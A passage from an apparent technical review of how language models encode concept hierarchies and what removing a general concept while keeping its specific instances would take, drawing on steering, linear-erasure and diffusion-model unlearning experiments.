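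*d* = Cov(*g*)⁺ E[*g*], scaled to length one.

The mean and covariance are computed only from the words in the category. The symbol ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used when a matrix has no inverse. The category's vector is *d* multiplied by the average inner product of the category's words with *d*.

The researchers first tested whether the vectors apply to new words. They fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and measured where the other 30% fell, on a scale where a perfect member scores 1 and a perfect non-member scores 0. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vocabulary so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words dropped to about 0.

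In the second test, the researchers steered the model by adding the vector for a parent contrast, such as plant-to-animal, and calculated how the log odds changed for that contrast and for a narrower one within it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these changes over pairs of tokens.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Contrast inside it | Effect on the inner contrast |
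|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering towards "animal" raises the log-odds of an animal token over a plant token by 5.13, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The average odds of a reptile over a mammal hardly change, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a typical pair, such as one particular mammal and one particular reptile, rise or fall by a factor of about three. The test involved no text, because the change is a fixed inner product that is the same in every context.

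The third test measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines clustered near 0, which means the two were nearly perpendicular. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in the larger LLaMA-3-8B.

### Random categories are perpendicular too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Whitening removes correlations, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it makes nearly all token vectors almost perpendicular to one another. Categories built from perpendicular tokens then satisfy the theorem even when the categories are meaningless.

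Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, and that after whitening their vectors *e*₁ to *e*₆ have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Call the first three tokens "bleggs" and the last three "rubes". Among the bleggs, call the first a "lant" and the second a "nant". Let the vector for each category be the mean of its tokens' vectors:

- blegg = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃)/3
- rube = (*e*₄ + *e*₅ + *e*₆)/3
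- lant = *e*₁
- nant = *e*₂

The inner product of blegg with lant is 1/3. The inner product of blegg with itself is three times 1/9, which is also 1/3. So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, as the theorem requires for a parent and child. Likewise, blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The example also reproduces the pattern in the steering table. Adding blegg − rube raises the log odds of the first token over the fourth by 2/3 but does not change the log odds of the first over the second. Any other way of sorting the six tokens into nested groups would work as well.

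Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular. They can be nearly perpendicular, because the cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on categories made of unrelated objects and found the same right angles and polytopes. They also found them with an untrained, random unembedding matrix, and with a set of emotion words in which "joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The polytopes are unsurprising too, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

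Park accepted in an online reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. One replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosines then move far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result. This control is weak because any two unrelated vectors would give a similar figure. If a child *c* and a random "parent" *r* are perpendicular and equally long, then *c* − *r* contains all of −*r*, and its cosine with *r* is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The random categories of Golechha and colleagues were nested, like bleggs and lants, and nested categories give cosines near 0.

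Shuffling the token vectors is a better control because it keeps the nested word lists but destroys their meaning. With complete lists, the shuffled vectors were still perpendicular. Park and colleagues explain this with a calculation that generalises the six-token example. The parent's average includes the child's words, and this overlap is exactly large enough to cancel the parent's inner product with itself.

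Estimating each vector from a separate random 70% of its words broke the nesting. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to cosines of around −0.2, which is large for a space of this size. In the shuffled case, a word overlaps only with itself, so a word missing from one sample contributes nothing, and the cancellation that had kept the vectors near perpendicular fails. In the real case, the animal words left out of a sample resemble those included, so the choice of sample matters little.

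Golechha and colleagues therefore show that right angles are not evidence of a taxonomy when the vectors come from complete nested lists. This weakens the evidence from the steering table, whose vectors were estimated from every word. It doesn't weaken the tests on held-out words, because shuffled categories fail those tests. It also doesn't explain why the vectors for sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial positive cosine. That similarity is expected if both vectors contain "animal", and it disappears when the categories are shuffled. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors do contain a component that animal words share, including animal words not used to estimate it, but the right angles add little to that finding.

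Whitening is still disputed. Park and colleagues report that the right angles disappear without it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares people's ratings of words with the words' positions along matching directions in a model, and finds that whitening weakens the correlation. It argues that human judgements draw on overlaps between features, which whitening removes. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no coherent features. For the word "Queen", the autoencoder's strongest features responded mostly to spellings of "king". Whitening may make concepts easier to tell apart but hide how closely they are related.

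### Taxonomy from word co-occurrence

A model can have a taxonomic geometry without having learned it for any purpose. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They counted pairs of nouns that occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared the counts with what chance would produce:

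*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. *M* is 0 when two words occur together only as often as chance predicts. On average, *M* falls as the number of steps between two words in WordNet increases. The fitted curve, 1.967 · exp(−1.235 × distance), drops to about 29% of its previous value with each step.

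Nava and Wyart assume that *M* depends only on this distance, apart from noise. This assumption is enough to predict the vectors of word2vec, an early method that learns from co-occurrence, because those vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of *M*. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the word vectors follows that pattern of numbers.

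In a small example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The two halves have the same shape, so swapping them changes no distances. Nava and Wyart prove that, because of such symmetries, every eigenvector can take one of two forms. Its numbers either depend only on a word's depth in the tree, or have opposite signs on the two branches below a single word and are zero everywhere else.

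The theorems also establish the order of the strongest patterns. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern in which every word has the same sign. Contrasts between branches higher in the tree rank above those lower down. For the seven-word tree, the fitted curve gives eigenvalues of about 3.5 for the depth pattern, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 each for flowers against trees and birds against fish. The broad contrast is stronger because it involves more words. "Animal", "bird" and "fish" all attract one another more than they attract the plants. The theorems require only that the curve is positive and falls with distance.

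To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, under 21 root words, and compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of real word vectors. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than they did after shuffling. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 roots, the match still beat shuffling for most roots. The match also held for Gemma without whitening, so this evidence for a taxonomy avoids the objection of Golechha and colleagues.

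Nava and Wyart then generated artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran the perpendicularity test of Park and colleagues on them, including the separate 70% samples. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, though with more variation than in Gemma. These vectors didn't come from a language model, and they weren't built to satisfy the requirement that steering towards "animal" leave the relative probability of mammals and birds unchanged. The geometry in Gemma therefore doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

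The explanation has gaps. It covers regular trees, whereas WordNet's branches differ in size, and the tests left out words with several competing senses. The theory predicts word2vec's geometry from first principles, but the same geometry has only been observed in Gemma. Gemma plausibly shares it because a model must learn which words occur together to predict the next word, but the theory doesn't describe how a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, develops this geometry.

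If the order of eigenvalues also holds for the vectors that developers edit, a broad contrast will account for more of the variation among those vectors than a narrow one, and removing a broad contrast will change the vectors more.

### Parents and children in intermediate layers

Most concept-erasure methods edit the intermediate layers, but Park and colleagues' whitening works only at the output. Nava and Wyart fed single words to Gemma and a small Llama model and looked for their coarse-to-fine pattern in the middle layers. The match was better than chance but much weaker than in the unembedding vectors.

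Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether a linear map can connect the hidden state of a child to that of its parent. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, extends linear relational embeddings, which approximate a relation by a matrix and a constant. It fits a separate map for each level of a taxonomy, so the step from "Japan" to "Eastern Asia" and the step from "Eastern Asia" to "Asia" get different maps, even though both are part-of. It has three steps:

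1. Prompt the model for the parent of "Osaka". Record the hidden state *s* at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer, and the state *o* for "Japan" in a later one.
2. Approximate the model's computation between them as *o* ≈ *Ws* + *c*. The matrix *W* is the average, over eight examples, of the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one.
3. Run the map backwards from the parent's states. The average of *W*⁺(*o* − *c*), scaled to length one, is the vector for "part of Japan", where *W*⁺ is a low-rank pseudo-inverse of *W*.

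The "part of Japan" vector acts as a prototype for the hidden states of things in Japan. Sakata and colleagues score such vectors on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often a child's hidden state has a larger inner product with its true parent's vector than with any other parent's. Causality is how often an edit changes the model's answer. For "Paris", the edit subtracts the "part of France" vector and adds the "part of Germany" vector at every layer. It succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

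The data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including names of several tokens such as "Babe Ruth". The researchers kept only the items whose parent the model could already pick from a list of options. They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The table gives accuracy and then causality for the items whose parent all four models could pick.

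| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

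The maps can identify a concept's parent category in every domain, though not perfectly. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed dolphins among the Cetacea, the group that includes whales, but then placed Cetacea among the fish. Edits are less reliable. One edit made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but another failed to make it call the basketball player LeBron James a tennis player.

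Research topics are readable but hard to steer. An information-retrieval topic, for instance, belongs to information systems, which belongs to computer science. Topics are less concrete than cities or animals, but this comparison can't show that models handle less concrete concepts differently. Topic names tend to be long, and when a parent's name has several tokens, the causality score uses the least likely one. The score also depends on the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, causality for topics doubled from 0.17 to 0.34 on that model's full set of items when the prompt was a plain sentence to complete instead of a multiple-choice question. Organisms are concrete, yet in Qwen3 14B they were as hard to steer as topics.

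The vectors that Sakata and colleagues found steer the model better than class means do. As a baseline, they averaged the hidden states of a parent class's children, which gives the class mean that linear erasure uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits with these averages succeeded for 10% of people, compared with 65% for the new vectors. For places, the rates were 42% and 67%. So the directions in which classes differ on average are not always the ones that best change the model's answers.

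Sakata and colleagues measured how much space the taxonomy takes up by varying the rank of the pseudo-inverse, which limits how many dimensions the vectors can use. Scores peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120. All the parents at one level of one domain share these dimensions, and each parent, such as "part of Japan", has one vector.

Different domains use different parts of the hidden state. Maps fitted on one domain often remained fairly accurate on another, but edits made with them mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains almost always failed. The dimensions the maps use also overlapped less between domains than within them. A probe trained on places could therefore seem to have found a general code for hierarchy even though the model's answers about organisms depend on something else. An eraser fitted only to places might leave the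 taxonomy of organisms intact.

The domains seem to share a shape. When Sakata and colleagues plotted the vectors, those for one branch, such as Africa, clustered together and separated by level within the branch. The researchers compared the shapes with persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records when clusters merge and loops form. The average distance between two taxonomic domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a taxonomic domain and nouns sampled from ordinary text, such as film reviews. Some of that gap may come from processing, because the researchers passed the taxonomic vectors through the fitted maps and scaled them to length one, but took the nouns' vectors straight from the model.

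## Removing a general concept while keeping its instances

No edit can remove "animal" and fully keep "mammal", because anyone who can tell that a text is about a mammal also knows that it is about an animal. This is true even if "mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular part, so that an edit can delete what mammals and birds share and keep what distinguishes them. Information theory shows how much information about the instances an edit must remove along with the general concept.

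### A child determines its parent

Let *X* be the edited hidden state, *C* the child concept of an input, such as "mammal" or "tree", and *P* its parent, such as "animal" or "plant". The entropy H(*C*) is the average number of bits needed to specify the child. The conditional entropy H(*C* | *P*) is the average number needed when the parent is already known. The mutual information I(*X*; *C*) is the average number of bits about the child that an ideal decoder, linear or nonlinear, could extract from *X*.

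Because the child determines the parent, information about the child splits into two parts:

I(*X*; *C*) = I(*X*; *P*) + I(*X*; *C* | *P*)

The last term is what *X* reveals about the child beyond its parent. It cannot exceed H(*C* | *P*), so

I(*X*; *P*) ≥ I(*X*; *C*) − H(*C* | *P*).

Suppose the parent concept "animal" has the children "mammal" and "bird", the parent "plant" has the children "tree" and "flower", and all four children are equally likely. Identifying the child takes 2 bits, 1 of which identifies the parent. Hidden states that keep both bits therefore also identify the parent, and perfectly removing the parent leaves at most 1 bit about the child. That bit might separate "mammal or tree" from "bird or flower", which is of little use for keeping "mammal" because it doesn't distinguish mammals from trees.

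In a larger taxonomy, perfect removal severely affects a reader even though it removes a small share of the information. With 1,000 equally likely children split evenly between two parents, it removes only 1 bit out of about 10. But if *X* carries no information about the parent, a reader must guess an animal equally often for animals and for plants. A reader that identifies 90% of animals correctly would therefore guess some animal for at least 90% of plants.

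The bound doesn't apply in the other direction. A hidden state that encodes only "animal" or "plant" fully identifies the parent concept but gives no information about which of its children is present. In principle, a model can therefore forget spaniels and keep dogs, but it can't keep spaniels if it forgets dogs completely.

### Four points in three dimensions

Linear erasure can make "animal" unreadable to linear probes while leaving "mammal" readable. This seems to escape the bound, but the edit only hides the parent concept and does not delete it. Suppose all hidden states for each child concept lie at a single point, and the four points are equally common. The table gives their original positions and their positions after each of three LEACE edits.

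| Concept | Original | "Animal" erased against "plant" | "Mammal" erased against everything else | "Mammal" erased against "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bird | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (4/3, −2/3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Tree | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−2/3, 1/3, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Flower | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (−2/3, 1/3, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
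| Mean squared change | – | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first coordinate separates animals from plants, the second separates mammals from birds, and the third separates trees from flowers. The parent direction is perpendicular to the differences between children, as in the geometry of Park and colleagues. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them. Erasing the distinction between animals and plants therefore sets the first coordinate to zero. Animals and plants then both have the mean (0, 0, 0), and no linear probe can distinguish them better than a constant guess under any convex loss.

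The parent can still be recovered. Animals have a nonzero second coordinate and plants a nonzero third one, so comparing |*x*₂| with |*x*₃| always identifies the parent. The four points remain distinct, so both bits of information about the child remain, and the bound implies that the parent's bit does too.

Even a single linear threshold does fairly well. The rule "plant if *x*₃ is above 1/2, otherwise animal" is right about mammals, birds and trees and wrong only about flowers. That is three out of four, when a constant guess gets two. The theorem allows this because, as before, accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a probe aims for +1 on plants and −1 on animals, and its output is *w* · *x*₃ + *b*. Its mean squared error is

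1 + *b*² + *w*²/2,

which is lowest when *w* and *b* are both zero. Any weight on *x*₃ brings the output for trees closer to its target, but pushes the output for flowers away and costs more overall.

Someone could still detect animals after the edit by training linear probes on the child concepts. One probe can perfectly separate mammals from everything else, and another can do the same for birds. An input is an animal if either probe fires. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only the parent labels given to the eraser.

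Real hidden states scatter around their class means, so these readers would make mistakes. But the means of *k* children can span up to *k* − 1 dimensions, and erasing a two-class parent removes only one. If a category has dozens of children, most of them will usually remain distinguishable, and the parent can then be recovered from them.

### "Mammal" as opposed to what?

To erase "mammal", LEACE needs examples with mammals and examples without them. The examples without mammals could be everything else in the data or only examples of the sibling concept, "bird". Both are reasonable readings of "remove mammal", but they produce different models.

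Against everything else, the class means differ along *s* = (1, 1, 0), and the two-class formula gives

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s* · (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)/3.

This edit moves mammals to (0, 0, 0), because LEACE leaves the overall mean in place and each class mean must end up there. A linear probe for mammals then fails, but a radius test, which measures distance from the mean, still identifies them because mammals are at distance 0 and everything else is at least 1.2 away.

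The edit also damages the parent concept, "animal". Half of the animals are mammals, so mammals differ from the rest of the data partly by being animals. Removing that difference reduces the distance between the means of "animal" and "plant" from 2 to about 1.5.

Erasing "mammal" against "bird" alone sets the second coordinate to zero. Mammals and birds merge at (1, 0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. This also removes "bird". Trees and flowers don't move, and the means of "animal" and "plant" stay 2 apart. A linear probe for "mammal" against everything else can still beat a constant guess, because it can rule out trees and flowers. That counts as leakage if the goal was to hide whether something is a mammal, but not if it was to make the model vague about kinds of animal.

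Adding a third sibling changes the result again. Suppose mammals, birds and fish are equally common and their representations form an equilateral triangle. Erasing the distinction between mammals and the other two moves mammals to the midpoint between birds and fish. Birds and fish stay distinct, but a nonlinear classifier could use that position to detect mammals.

The examples without the concept, called the contrast class, help define what to remove. For example, erasing "animal" with every other kind of text as the contrast class would also remove some of what separates living things from rocks and contracts, whereas using only text about plants would leave "living thing" mostly intact. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) makes a related distinction for classifiers. It sorts unlearning requests by whether the data to forget, the model's output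 labels and the concept the user means are each a subset, a class or a superclass. For instance, a user might supply examples of one class but want the whole superclass forgotten.

### Do general concepts need larger edits?

The size of a LEACE edit has a simple formula when there are two classes. If their means differ along a direction *s* of length one, the mean squared change is

1 / (*s*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *s*),

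where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Now suppose *s* lies along a principal axis of the data, which is an eigenvector of Σ, and the variance along that axis is *λ*. Then Σ⁻¹*s* = *s*/*λ*, and the edit size is exactly *λ*. In the four-point example, erasing "animal" against "plant" costs 1, the variance of the first coordinate. Erasing "mammal" against "bird" costs 1/2, the variance of the second.

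So erasing a coarse concept causes more change if coarse contrasts account for more of the variance. Nava and Wyart's theory of word co-occurrence predicts that they do. Its eigenvalues are proportional to the variance of the word vectors along each contrast. In their seven-word tree, erasing the contrast between plants and animals should therefore cause about 1.5 times as much mean squared change as erasing the contrast between birds and fish.

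The size of the edit also depends on how common the concept is. If a concept applies to a share *p* of the data, and its mean lies at distance *d* from the mean of everything else, then any edit that makes the two means equal has a mean squared change of at least *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². This minimum is 0.16*d*² for a concept that covers 20% of the data and 0.0475*d*² for one that covers 5%. A parent covers everything its children cover, so its share is larger. But its distance *d* may be smaller, because a child's vector contains its parent's vector plus something more. This would offset part of the difference.

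These results are all derived mathematically, and applying them to language models requires further assumptions. Real concepts may not lie along principal axes, and the coarse-to-fine order was weak in the middle layers. A large edit is not necessarily damaging, since much of the change may be the removal of the concept itself.

### Erasing superclasses from image generators

The most direct experiments on erasing concepts at several levels of generality use text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a prompt. Most of the erasure methods change the model's weights so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces something else.

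*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SEE. It has 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as "vehicle" and "furniture". Each object appears in 64 prompts that vary its size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and made four images per prompt. To test superclasses, they erased a word such as "vehicle" and then prompted the model for its subclasses. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, to classify each image by superclass.

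| Erased superclass | Recognised before erasure | Recognised after erasure, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

The rate stayed above 80% with every method for seven of the 11 superclasses. Models still drew bicycles after "vehicle" was erased and a large pizza after "food" was erased. Erasure worked best on "kitchen" and "indoor", perhaps because these name places more than kinds of thing, but "outdoor" hardly changed.

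Saha and colleagues count these images as failures because they define erasing a concept as erasing everything below it. Someone who wanted to remove "vehicle" and keep bicycles might call the same images a success. The images can't be used to decide which reading is right, because a picture of a bicycle is also a picture of a vehicle, and a generator that keeps the specific concept must still depict the general one. The edits mainly removed the model's response to the word "vehicle".

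Erasure also damaged concepts that should have stayed. Averaged over the benchmark, CLIP recognised these concepts in about 92% of images before the edits and in only 53 to 67% afterwards. The damage was greatest for the concepts closest to the erased ones. For example, no edited model could produce a blue chair after the erasure of "blue couch". The erased concepts and their variants still appeared in 23 to 34% of images, and a model that no longer drew "a bird" could still draw a red bird.

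The researchers then tried to remove a parent concept, "couch", by erasing 63 of its children, such as "red couch" and "large couch", either all at once or one after another. Couches still appeared after the children were erased all at once. Erasing them one by one worked better, though two of the methods still produced couch-like objects. Erasing even a complete list of children may therefore fail to remove the parent, depending on how the edits combine.

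### Characters, series and brands

Interference between edits gets worse when the targets are related, as they are in copyright claims. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of about 300 fictional characters, grouped into series and then into brands. Erasing a brand means erasing all its characters, up to 62 of them.

The method, DyME, trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each character. For each prompt, it switches on only the adapters that the prompt requires. Adapters for similar concepts tend to change the model in similar directions and disrupt one another, so DyME trains them to make perpendicular changes. In a test on two ordinary objects at a time, a target still appeared in 2% of images, compared with 40% when the changes were not constrained to be perpendicular.

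The next table covers series and brands, which Liu and colleagues grouped into three sizes by number of characters. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images that still showed an erased character, and the second is the percentage that correctly showed a series or brand that should have stayed. MACE and SalUn are earlier methods.

| Target | Unedited | DyME | MACE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
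| Small series | 90.5 / 72.5 | 4.5 / 72.5 | 11.5 / 19.0 | 25.5 / 65.0 |
| Medium series | 93.0 / 67.0 | 8.0 / 67.0 | 7.5 / 18.0 | 22.0 / 50.5 |
| Large series | 95.5 / 51.5 | 17.5 / 51.5 | 5.0 / 7.0 | 44.5 / 36.0 |
| Small brand | 86.5 / 61.5 | 6.5 / 61.5 | 13.0 / 23.5 | 37.5 / 45.5 |
| Medium brand | 90.0 / 10.5 | 24.5 / 10.5 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 30.5 / 5.0 |
| Large brand | 92.0 / 7.5 | 51.0 / 7.5 | 4.5 / 2.5 | 49.0 / 3.5 |

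DyME removes a group of characters less completely as the group grows. Erased characters still appear in 4.5% of images for a small series and in 51% for a large brand. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counts an image as a failure if any character from the group appears, so larger groups have more chances to fail. MACE still removes large groups, but it also removes most other content.

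Even the unedited model's score falls from 72.5% to 7.5%, because recognisable brands are hard to draw. The second numbers therefore don't show that broad removal causes more damage. DyME matches the unedited model exactly because it leaves the adapters off when a prompt doesn't involve an erased character. That protection depends on correctly identifying what each prompt is about and on controlling the running system.

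A brand is also an unusual parent concept, because its characters share an owner but may have little in common visually. "Animal" includes knowledge that applies to animals in general, so the results for brands are better evidence about removing many things at once than about removing something general.

### Keeping the parent and erasing the children

Removing many instances can damage their parent concept, although the information bound allows removal without this damage. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing a person as they erased more celebrities. After they erased 30 concepts under "person" or "bird", models edited with three existing methods, including MACE, no longer drew coherent images of the parent concept.

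Tu and colleagues instead group the targets by parent, for example jay, macaw and bald eagle under "bird", and train one adapter per group. The adapter adds *ABh* to a layer's output, where *h* is the vector for the text and *A* and *B* are matrices. They choose *B* so that it sends the main directions in descriptions of the parent to zero, then freeze *B* and train only *A*. If *h* lies in those directions, *Bh* is zero, and the output for "bird" stays the same however *A* changes during training. This resembles erasing "mammal" against "bird" in the four-point example, where the edit stays perpendicular to "animal".

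They tested it by erasing 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts from one model. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4.2% of images, compared with 9.2% for MACE. The CLIP score for how well images of the parent concepts matched their prompts was 26.09, compared with 25.51 for MACE and 22.05 for a method that erased more aggressively. Their main comparison omits the unedited model's score, so it doesn't show how much damage remained.

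Choosing *B* carefully may also matter less than the theory suggests. In a separate comparison, an ordinary adapter scored 25.19 on the parents. Freezing *B* at random values raised the score to 26.08, and choosing *B* to avoid the parent raised it to 26.21, so most of the improvement came from giving the adapter less freedom.

### What should replace the erased concept?

Many methods for removing a concept from an image generator need a replacement target, which is what the model should draw instead. The target might be an empty prompt, a sibling concept, or the parent concept, also called a hypernym. Like a contrast class, the target determines which differences the edit removes.

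*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu et al., 2025) compared seven replacements for the same erased concept in each of five groups of related objects. For "English springer", a dog breed, the replacements were a synonym, two closely related concepts such as another breed, the hypernym "dog", two unrelated things and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A close relative of the target preserved other concepts best in all five groups. With every replacement, the damage mainly affected concepts closely related to the target, along with a few objects that the model had drawn poorly before the erasure.

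The hypernym can also work well. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, used it to erase 12 objects from FLUX, a newer image generator, without changing any weights. At each generation step, their method computes the difference between how the model would change the image for the hypernym and for the target. It applies a correction only if the image is moving towards the target. The target remained recognisable in 3.3% of images, down from 88.3%, and recognition of the other 11 objects was 86.3%. Those 11 were mostly unrelated to the target, so the test provides little evidence about the effect on neighbours such as other dog breeds.

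Replacing a concept with a hypernym too close to it may leave some of the concept in place. When "instrument" replaced "French horn", 5% of images still showed a French horn, compared with 25% for "brass instrument". For "chain saw", the figures were 5% with "tool" and 15% with "power tool". Each figure comes from only 20 images, so the differences are four images and two images. The researchers also warn against replacing "dog" with "pet". Even the most general word has to produce some particular thing in an image, and a picture of a pet is likely to show a dog.

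*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for siblings that exclude the target's defining features. It also made the closest comparison between a parent and its child, erasing "dog" and "corgi" from Stable Diffusion with the same method. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the target.

| Replacement | Dog | Corgi | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 97.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
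| Fixed generic concept, such as "sky" | 74.5% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| Selected sibling | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Dog" was much harder to erase than "corgi" with the first two replacements, but the difference nearly disappeared when the replacement was a sibling concept. To find out why, the researchers copied one layer at a time from the edited model into the original and measured how much each copy weakened the target concept. The effect was spread across more layers for "dog" than for "corgi". Across 300 objects, celebrities and artistic styles, concepts whose effects were spread across more layers also tended to be harder to erase.

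This fits the idea that general concepts are harder to remove, but only one pair provides direct evidence for it. "Pig" is about as general as "dog", yet it was easy to erase with every replacement. "Dog" may be harder to erase because the model can draw dogs in many ways, or because pictures of dogs are common in its training data.

### From images to language

The image experiments make it plausible that specific concepts survive the removal of a general concept and that closely related concepts are damaged most. There are reasons not to apply the numbers to language models. An image generator responds to words in a prompt, and an edit to its response to "vehicle" can easily miss "car". A language model also has to write about cars and reason from the fact that they are vehicles. Its text, unlike a picture, can show that it has kept a specific concept but lost the general one, for example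 by describing a bicycle correctly but failing to group it with lorries.

The measurements also differ. Classifiers judged the finished images, so the results don't show whether a probe could still detect "vehicle" in the edited model's internal vectors.

A better test would erase nested concepts such as "spaniel", "dog", "mammal" and "animal" from the same language model, using the same method and explicit contrast classes. It would then measure how well linear and nonlinear probes recover each erased concept, and how much knowledge of the other levels remains. No such test seems to exist yet. *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (2025) has a similar structure, since it unlearns medical data at the level of an institution, a patient, a study or a section of a report. But these levels are nested collections of records, so unlearning an institution means unlearning all its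 patients, with no need to preserve the lower levels.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) further trained two small language models on text about invented entities that belonged to a taxonomy. The models learned to extend properties to other members of a category. When training continued on ordinary data alone, both the memorised facts and the ability to generalise from them faded within a few hundred steps. The general knowledge was no more durable than the particular facts, at least when it was newly learned. Because the two faded together, the experiment does not show whether an edit could remove one and spare the other.

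## How models encode relations, and what removing one would take

Linear erasure is hard to apply to relations such as capital-of because it needs a label for every hidden state. Paris by itself can't be labeled "capital-of" or "not capital-of", because it is the capital of France but not of Italy.

### Why a relation is not a label on one hidden state

One possible fix is to label pairs. Suppose we join the hidden state of a country to that of a city, and label the pair by whether the city is the country's capital:

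- True pairs: (France, Paris) and (Italy, Rome)
- False pairs: (France, Rome) and (Italy, Paris)

Each country and each city appears once in each class, so the two classes have the same mean. By the equal-means theorem, the relation is already guarded against linear probes in these pairs, and LEACE would change nothing. But a nonlinear probe that compares the two halves of each pair can label all four pairs correctly. The same happens with any number of countries, as long as the false pairs use each country and city as often as the true pairs.

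Some labels fit a single hidden state, but they capture something other than the relation. "Is a capital" is a property that Paris shares with Rome. "Is the capital of France" fixes the country, so it is a property of Paris alone. When a model processes "Rome is the capital of France", a later hidden state may represent the sentence as false, but erasing that representation would remove information about truth rather than the relation.

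### Approximating a relation with a matrix

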